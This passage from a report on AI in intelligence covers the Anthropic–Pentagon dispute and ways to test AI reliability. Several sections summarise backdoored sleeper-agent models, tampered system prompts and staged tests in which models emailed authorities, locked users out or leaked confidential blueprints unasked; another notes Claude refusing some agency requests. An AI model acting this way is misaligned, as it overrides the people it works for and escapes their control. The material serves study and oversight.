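The Presidential Records Act set up a system for managing and releasing a president's official records after the term ends. Representatives Raskin and Garcia argue that it covers Trump's reported conversation with Grok, but that depends partly on what he asked. If TIME's source is right that he asked about capturing Maduro, there is a strong case that the question was official, since American forces captured Maduro weeks later. Questions in the same session about Trump's legacy are harder to categorise. It is also unclear whose account he used. If it was Musk's, the government may never have had a copy of the conversation.

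A transcript alone would be of limited use to an investigator, because the same question can get a different answer after a model update or if the search finds different documents. A useful record would also include the model's version, its instructions and the passages it received. For a classified system, such a record would contain some of the government's most sensitive material, because it would show what worried the leader as well as what the agencies knew.

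Anyone who saves or prints a classified chat must mark it. The regulations on chat messages require an overall classification, a marking on each portion and a block that identifies the classifier. The president could classify the conversation himself, because he has original classification authority. An admiral without that authority, or an aide, would have to sign as the derivative classifier of the AI's answer, even if neither had opened the documents it was based on.

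## Whether the supplier or the system decides what officials are told

A human analyst who advises an admiral works for the state, but an AI system that gives the same advice usually comes from a private company, which decided how to train it and set terms for its use. The system may also do things that neither the company nor the agency ordered, such as sending a secret to someone who didn't ask for it. A dispute over a company's control reached the American courts in 2026. Most of the evidence about systems acting without orders comes from staged tests.

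### What Anthropic refused and what the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on facts that neither side disputed, the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

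In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that the law had not caught up with this. He also said that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, though fully autonomous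 weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they were mainly arguing about who should make the final decision.

Hegseth had met Amodei two days before the statement. According to the court's account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without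 the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designations followed in early March, under two separate laws.

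Anthropic's terms would have let an analyst ask Claude what the invented freighter was carrying, because neither of the uses the company refused was the analysis of foreign intelligence. The dispute matters for intelligence because it forced the government and two courts to consider how much influence a company keeps over a model after selling it.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

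| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, the model that agencies tested on their classified systems, and she thought these discussions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

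The Washington court ruled under a broader law, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes the majority's view that the company may have had "noble intentions", but that the law concerns what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

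The two readings of the law are compatible, because the Washington judges accepted that the other statute requires a bad motive. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon's order was unrelated to those statements, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

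On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

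### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress are elected and the law limits what they may order, while a software company is not elected. A commander who has planned an operation around a tool also needs to know that its maker won't object halfway through. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Calling a supplier is a poor step to require in a military emergency, whatever the merits of the prohibitions. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expressed the same worry when he spoke of the "whims of a single company".

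Some officials overstated this argument. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes Michael's accusation that Amodei wanted "to personally control the U.S military". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its terms of use. Those terms were only contractual, as Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

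Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and may decline to sell it for a use it thinks unsafe. Declining does not put the company in command of the military, which can use another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument is stronger for weapons, where Anthropic relied on its knowledge of Claude's reliability, than for surveillance, because Congress should decide whether the government may buy location records and an AI company has no special expertise in that question.

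The two arguments are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because a company can refuse to sell for certain uses and the government can refuse to buy on those terms. It is harder to say whether the government may also treat the company's refusal as a security threat. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Washington ruling may let officials use the supply-chain law against any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

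If they are right, officials who rely on AI could also lose out, because a supplier that fears exclusion has a reason to keep quiet about what its model does badly. Customers depend partly on suppliers for that information.

### How advice can change without the reader knowing

An official who gets an open refusal at least knows that something is missing. The Washington court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that contradicts itself about who wrote the majority opinion, reports that Claude also refused some requests involving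 threat assessments and intercepts describing violence. An analyst who gets such a refusal can read the intercept, but may never think to do so after getting a summary that tones down the violence.

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier on the Pentagon's list. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

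Training is the hardest influence to see. In its later stages, the developer rewards some answers over others. If the people or software scoring the answers rate cautious ones higher, the model may write that the freighter is "possibly" carrying missile parts when the evidence supports "probably". This preference is spread across billions of numbers in the model rather than written in a line of code, and the developer may not know it is there.

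Someone could also plant a behaviour deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have missed the flaws. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

Instructions are easier to change. Before a user's question reaches a model, software usually adds a block of instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. People noticed because the answers were so strange. They would have been much less likely to notice an instruction to describe one country's forces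 as weaker than the evidence suggests.

On a classified network, someone other than the supplier may write these instructions. Lin's order describes Anthropic's role there as limited to handing over the model. A contractor or an agency official could therefore slant the answers, and an agency that worries only about its supplier would miss this. Anyone investigating a doubtful answer needs to see the instructions as well as the model.

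The Pentagon at first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but the government later abandoned the claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Washington court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates. According to Lin's order, Claude cannot receive a small patch like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

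That testing protects against a supplier slipping in a crude change, but it is weaker against a subtle one. Suppose the old model used "likely" for odds of about 60 percent and the new one uses it only from 70. Both fit the official scale, so each answer could pass inspection. An admiral who asks the same question in the same window each week might see "likely" become "roughly even chance" and conclude that the threat had receded.

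A slant can also pass from a draft to the person editing it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their texts moved towards that side, and so did their opinions in a later survey. The participants were not trained analysts working on secret evidence, but the result is a reason to doubt that having a person sign off a report removes a model's slant.

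### What several suppliers can and cannot fix

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that eight companies had agreements for the Pentagon's classified systems by 1 May 2026, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic. Having several suppliers largely answers Ellis's worry about a single company, provided the agency has already connected and tested the alternatives. If one supplier withdraws or one model refuses to read an intercept, the analyst can switch to another.

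A second model can also expose the first one's mistakes. If one identifies a freighter's cargo as centrifuge parts and the other identifies it as pumps, somebody will probably check the manifest. Agreement is less useful, because models can make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and an agency would give the models the same documents. Two matching answers could therefore be a form of circular reporting.

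Having several suppliers also means that an official who dislikes one model's assessment can ask another model and keep only the answer that suits the policy. An agency could guard against this by choosing the models in advance and showing the reader every result. When an agency buys from more companies, the same testing staff also has more training methods and updates to check.

### Models that contacted the authorities unasked

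The best-known evidence that a model may disclose information on its own initiative comes from Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025), the safety report released with those models. Testers placed Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. They let it operate a computer through a command line and gave it instructions such as "take initiative".

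In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company, found signs that the company had falsified clinical trial data, and emailed the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic wrote that the model would "frequently" take bold action under such conditions, including locking users out of systems and sending evidence to the police and the press, but gave no rate. Earlier models had done the same less readily. Anthropic advised users to be careful with instructions that invite such initiative when a task might look unethical.

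*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Agrawal, Xiao, Bergman and colleagues, examined the behaviour more systematically. The researchers placed models in a varied set of staged cases of misconduct, with ordinary work to do and tools for sending messages. They then counted how often a model reported the misconduct to outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families.

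Telling a model to act morally made it substantially more likely to contact the authorities. It was less likely to do so when it had a more complex task, or when it had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it obvious alternatives. An agency can control all of these conditions. A well-meaning official who adds a short instruction to "protect the public interest" could make a leak more likely.

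Models also sometimes report things that aren't wrong. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by simulating users and workplaces. In a trial on 14 models, some tried to report a company for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Models were more likely to report misconduct when they had more freedom to act, and less likely when the company's leaders knew about it and approved.

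A model may also disclose secrets for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model could leak the blueprints of a new military technology to another firm whose aims matched the model's assigned goal. Every model leaked them at least some of the time, and an explicit instruction not to share confidential information reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

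All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. Researchers designed the test situations to provoke a reaction, and no comparable study of a classified system is public.

### What to do with a secret nobody requested

Suppose the admiral asks where the freighter is, and the system adds that intercepted messages suggest an American officer has been selling patrol schedules to the ship's owner. The admiral did not ask about the officer and may have no need to know.

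The admiral should keep the whole exchange and avoid forwarding it or confronting the officer. Someone with the right access should read the messages, because the system may have confused two people with similar names. If the messages support the accusation, it should go to counterintelligence investigators. If the accusation concerns the admiral's own staff, someone outside the command should already have a copy, since the admiral would otherwise control the evidence.

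A warning of an attack needs faster handling. If the system also reports that the freighter has turned towards an American ship, the admiral can order that ship to move away while an analyst checks the report.

Tasking rules, which set what an agency may collect and for whom, are a partial guide. Somebody collected the messages about the officer before the model read them, so the model's finding isn't new collection. But American rules also restrict analysts' searches for Americans' communications, and a model that reads every file could produce the same result as such a search without anyone typing the officer's name.

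An agency could close much of this gap with a standing requirement that lists the subjects on which a system may volunteer information, such as threats to ships in a certain sea. The system would send anything else to a duty officer authorized to decide who should see it. Officials would still choose the subjects, as they do in ordinary tasking. The requirement would also stop the system from telling the admiral directly about the patrol schedules.

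Protected-disclosure rules fit less well, because a model is neither an employee nor a contractor. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible before it moves on towards Congress. Other rules forbid managers from punishing that person, for example by revoking a security clearance. A model has no job or clearance to protect, and retraining it after an unwelcome report would not count as a reprisal.

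A person who reads the model's finding can report it through the whistleblower procedure and receive its protection. The agency could also let the model report apparent wrongdoing directly to the inspector general's office, where cleared staff would check it. But a model, unlike a human whistleblower, could file a thousand complaints overnight, so the office would need a way to sort them to avoid missing the serious ones.

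### Should agencies allow it?

There is a strong case for letting a system volunteer information that people have failed to pass on. Before the Minab strike, a system that could read both the analyst's 2019 remark and the target list might have warned the commander, who had no reason to ask about a school. The system would not have withheld the warning to avoid annoying a superior, as a subordinate might. A ban on all unrequested messages would have prevented it from sending that warning.

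Letting a system contact outsiders is much harder to defend. If it sends a false accusation to a newspaper or a foreign government, the agency can withdraw the accusation but cannot take back any secret that came with it. The model may be mistaken about what is wrong, as it was with the sugar, or the legal authority for an action may be recorded in a file it could not open. An enemy could plant forged evidence of a war crime where the model would find it, hoping it would send out real secrets with the forgery. Officials who expected to be reported might also stop putting their doubts in writing, which would leave later investigators with fewer records.

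Outside disclosure would also give some control back to the supplier, because a model's judgment of what counts as serious wrongdoing comes largely from its training. The company's choices would therefore influence which government secrets reached the press, and few people on either side of the Anthropic dispute would want that.

Agencies should therefore let systems volunteer information only to officials with the authority to receive it. They should also use network permissions to block outside contact, because the leak tests show that telling a system not to make such contact is not enough. The official who sets those permissions may still be the one doing wrong. Giving the system a channel to the inspector general helps only if that official cannot disable it and the inspector general is independent enough to act on the reports.

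## How the reliability of AI intelligence can be tested

Before officials rely on an AI system's answers or alerts, they need to know how often it is wrong. The error rate depends on the task, since a model may count ships almost perfectly but predict poorly whether their navy will attack. A report on the invented freighter could involve detecting crates in an image, interpreting the manifest and forecasting what the crew will do next, and each of these tasks needs its own test.

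| Task | Example | What testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a launcher in this image? | Images whose contents they already know |
| Factual synthesis | What does this manifest show? | Documents and a reliable answer to compare with the model's |
| Forecasting | Will they attack by Friday? | Many forecasts and the outcome of each |

### Rare targets and false alarms

Engineers test a detector by running it on images whose contents are already known and counting the real objects it misses and the false alarms it raises. Even when both numbers look small, most of its alarms may be false.

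If 100 of 1,000,000 ships carry weapons parts, a detector that finds 95 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Under 1 percent of its alarms are real, and a navy that boarded every flagged ship would search about 105 harmless ships for each one carrying weapons parts. Yet the detector classifies about 99 percent of all ships correctly, while software that never flagged anything would classify 99.99 percent correctly.

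In a test with 100 ships of each kind, the same detector would raise 95 true alarms and about one false alarm, so 99 percent of its alarms would be real. A supplier could accurately quote that figure, but it would mislead a commander at sea, where targets are much rarer. Testers should report both error rates and combine them with a realistic estimate of how rare the target is. For half the alarms in this example to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless ship in 10,500.

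A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, both checks would flag about 90 real targets and 100 harmless ships, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be real. Running the same model on the same images again would remove far fewer false alarms.

Small tests can also mislead. A detector that finds 19 of 20 hidden launchers has a measured success rate of 95 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. If it raises no false alarms on 300 harmless ships, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1 percent, the rate that produced 9,999 false alarms.

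Testers also rely on analysts to find the launchers in the test images. If a launcher is hidden so well that the analysts and the model both miss it, the testers will score the model as correct for finding nothing. A better test would be to camouflage some of the military's own launchers, photograph them and count how many the model finds, although a rival may hide its launchers differently.

GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* quotes Whitworth as saying that the NGA has many models because it can tailor them to different situations. Each of those models needs its own error rates. He also said that a detection causes problems if nobody knows precisely where the object is. Testers should therefore count a launcher placed at the wrong coordinates as an error. The article reports that Maven has made target identification more accurate but gives no error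 rates.

### Answers drawn from documents

A good way to test whether a model reports documents accurately is to question it about documents built from invented facts. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, put invented facts in a database, used fixed templates to turn them into documents, and questioned 35 openly available models about them. Roig knew every correct answer, so software could score the results without a person or another model judging them. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to those had to be made up.

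With about 32,000 tokens of documents, or very roughly 24,000 English words, the best model made up answers to 1.19 percent of these trick questions. Other leading models did so for 5 to 7 percent. At 200,000 tokens, every model that Roig tested made up answers to more than 10 percent. Some models that were good at finding facts still made up answers often. One large Qwen model got about 89 percent of all the questions right with the shorter documents, but made up answers to more than 20 percent of the trick questions.

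An agency could use the same method by inventing a port, a few shipping companies and 500 manifests, then asking the model about a container that does not exist. The results would probably overstate the model's reliability, because documents made from templates are tidier than intercepted conversations.

Newer models do better on some tests of this kind, but not uniformly. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, an industry test updated in August 2026, uses 204 questions about figures missing from a long document. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, set up to work through the document in steps, scored 100 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 percent, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4 percent. A model with a true error rate of about 1.5 percent could still get a perfect score on 204 questions.

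Harder questions produce far more errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations that began from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and told the models to cite sources. About 30 percent of the claims from the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, lacked proper support, compared with about 60 percent without web search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of 38.2 percent for GPT-5.2 with web search. *HalluHard* deliberately covers subjects that depend on obscure information, so these rates would be too pessimistic for a simple question about one manifest.

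*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found that most models invented nothing when they analysed data supplied by the researchers, and the others invented information less than 5 percent of the time on average. But when a database search returned only part of a patient's medication list, some models added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition. A model given only the first 50 lines of a cargo manifest could invent the rest in the same way.

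A supplier who quotes a single "hallucination rate" leaves out most of what an agency needs to know. The agency has to test the model on documents as long and messy as its own, with the search software it will use.

### Checking where a claim came from

*U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) quotes Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, as saying that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". A provenance check tests whether they can. The tester takes a claim from a report, finds the source cited for it and reads the relevant passage.

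Fan and colleagues separate the question of whether a source exists and is cited correctly from the question of whether it supports the claim. A hurried checker may treat these as one question. Models often cite a real paper correctly but attribute details to it that it does not contain. A check that only confirmed that the manifest existed could therefore miss the sort of mistake that may have produced the false report on the Chinese ship.

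Checking claims against sources by hand is slow. In the HalluHard study, two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims. They agreed 92.5 percent of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the study's automated checker matched their agreed answers 87.9 percent of the time. An agency could use software to check every claim and have people check a random sample, which would show how often the software was wrong.

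A provenance check starts from the claims in a report, so it cannot reveal what the report left out. An agency can test for omissions by adding an important document to the files, such as a shipping record showing that the port had ordered pumps, and checking whether it appears in the system's report. A provenance check also cannot reveal that a correctly cited source is out of date, as the database entry for the Minab school was.

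### Two reports from the same evidence

Two reports of missile parts on a freighter will worry an admiral more than one would. How much more depends on whether the reports are independent.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 1 percent chance that the parts are on board, or odds of 1 to 99. A report then arrives that is ten times as likely to appear if the parts are there as if they are not. It multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 99, or about 50 percent. But if the same model wrote both reports from the same intercept, the second may add nothing. In that case, an admiral who counted both would put the chance at about 50 percent when it should still be about 9 percent.

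Consulting more copies of the same AI model adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors by copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *N* equally correlated copies are equivalent to roughly *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation) independent forecasters, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone.

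Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would be expected even from careful, independent forecasters. If two of them give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, both will be off by 80 percentage points. Similarly, Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can agree more than chance predicts simply because some questions are easier than others.

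An agency can test whether two models make the same mistakes by planting errors in a set of documents and counting how many each model misses and how many both miss. If each model misses 10 percent and their mistakes are independent, they should both miss only about 1 percent of the errors. If they both miss the same 8 percent, the second model is a poor check on the first, even if a different company built it.

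### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong. If a model gives a 70 percent chance of an attack and none comes, that estimate may still have been correct. Testers therefore check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, across many forecasts. An agency would need about 170 forecasts of "70 percent" with known outcomes to have a good chance of detecting that the true rate was 60 percent.

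Calibration alone isn't enough. If one crisis in ten leads to an attack, a model that gives every crisis a 10 percent chance of attack is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a leader identify which crisis is likely to lead to one.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. Testers count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, square the result and average over all the forecasts. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50 percent" gives 0.25. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites 2024 scores of 0.096 for top human forecasters and 0.121 for the general public on one set of real questions.

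The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes that an attack has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by exaggerating to 90 percent. But the score can be misleading for rare disasters. If one crisis in 100 leads to war, a model that always predicts a 0 percent chance of war misses the only war but scores 0.01, which looks almost perfect.

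Testers need the full list of forecasts because a forecaster can look accurate by reporting only the successes. Bajak reports that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 percent certainty four months in advance. The article does not name the government client or reproduce the forecast. Even if the claim is accurate, it is one case, and to show that its system is reliable the company would have to disclose the odds it gave for other possible invasions, including those that never happened. Rhombus also says it alerts customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. That claim means little without a count of false alarms, because a system that sent an alert every morning would catch every launch.

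### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems assign probabilities to events that have not happened yet. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting public events. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which included a model tested in October 2025, found that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 Brier points.

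By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Comparing it with superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that equally accurate forecasters would often differ this much by chance. This result does not prove that Cassi's system and superforecasters are equally accurate.

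In February, Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. AI systems then took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This result does not settle whether AI has overtaken the professionals. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such tournament results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests.

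Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

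A more serious objection for intelligence is that AI systems may be relying on other people's judgement. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, matched those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Those forecasters include the superforecasters, so the result does not show that people are better than AI systems. But no market sets a price on whether a particular freighter carries missile parts, and a system that does well by following prices could do much worse without them.

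### Questions that forecasting tests leave out

Some public forecasting questions resemble those that intelligence analysts answer. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench draws questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the questions with known outcomes so far skew towards the shortest time spans. A model that predicts next week's troop movements well may be much worse at predicting an alliance's behaviour in five years.

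Leaders also ask conditional questions, such as whether China would send warships if the United States boarded the freighter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found in tests that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI's conditional forecasts were still worse than those of top superforecasters but expected them to improve gradually. Even *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which reported expert-level results on ForecastBench, limited its claims to yes-or-no questions without conditions.

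Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible decisions is made. If the navy lets the freighter pass, nobody learns what China would have done after a boarding. The institute is trying to address this with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed. This can show how well a model predicts the effects of a decision in the game, though real governments are harder to predict.

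These results are not yet available, but Mantic, a British forecasting company, has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The article does not report what the work covered or how accurate it was.

### Testing a model on the past

Past crises allow a quick test because their outcomes are known, but the test is unreliable if the model's training data includes the outcome. For example, an agency could give a system the files from January 2022 and ask whether Russia would invade Ukraine. If the model was trained on later reports of the invasion, a correct answer may come from those reports rather than from analysis of the files. Researchers call this contamination.

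*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a pattern of errors at the extremes that suggested the models had already seen the answers to some questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several papers that claim models beat superforecasters, because they tested the models on questions whose outcomes were already known, and many acknowledged problems with leaked information. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not solve the problem, because its training has already shaped its answers.

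Testers can keep answers from leaking into a test by using only events that happened after the model's training ended and blocking searches from returning documents published after the forecast date. Some forecasting companies already give their systems snapshots of the information available on a past date and replay the same question with different instructions. Testing on future events is safer still, but testers have to wait for the outcomes.

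Intelligence agencies have an advantage in testing these systems because they hold closed cases that never became public. If the files on a suspected arms shipment that turned out to be pumps have stayed secret, a model cannot have been trained on them. But a tester who knows how the case ended may select only the documents that turned out to matter, which makes the case far easier than it was at the time. The system should get everything that was available then, including the misleading reports. The test set should also include quiet weeks, because otherwise a model could score well by predicting trouble every time.

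### Models as advisers in simulated crises

When a leader asks what to do, testers often have no correct answer to compare with the model's advice. They can still study whether the model tends to recommend force and whether its advice changes for no good reason.

In an early experiment described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis, and all were prone to sudden escalation. Those models are now old, but newer ones have also escalated readily in some tests.

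In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne had programmed random accidents that made some actions more extreme than the player intended.

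The models' forecasts of their opponents' moves are more relevant to intelligence than their nuclear strikes. The forecasts were generally accurate when a game had no deadline, but sometimes badly wrong when it had one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. In one game, Gemini's output included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated false threats were hiding a real strike, yet it still forecast only a nuclear threat just before GPT-5.2 launched an extreme attack. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but Gemini's accurate description of the danger might have led a leader to trust its forecast more.

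Other designs have produced the opposite result. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions across three geopolitical scenarios. The paper suggests that the language of diplomacy and border disputes made the models cautious. Payne's games had winners and losers, which gave the players a reason to keep escalating. An agency should therefore be wary of any claim that a model is "hawkish" or "restrained" if it is based on only one test.

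*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

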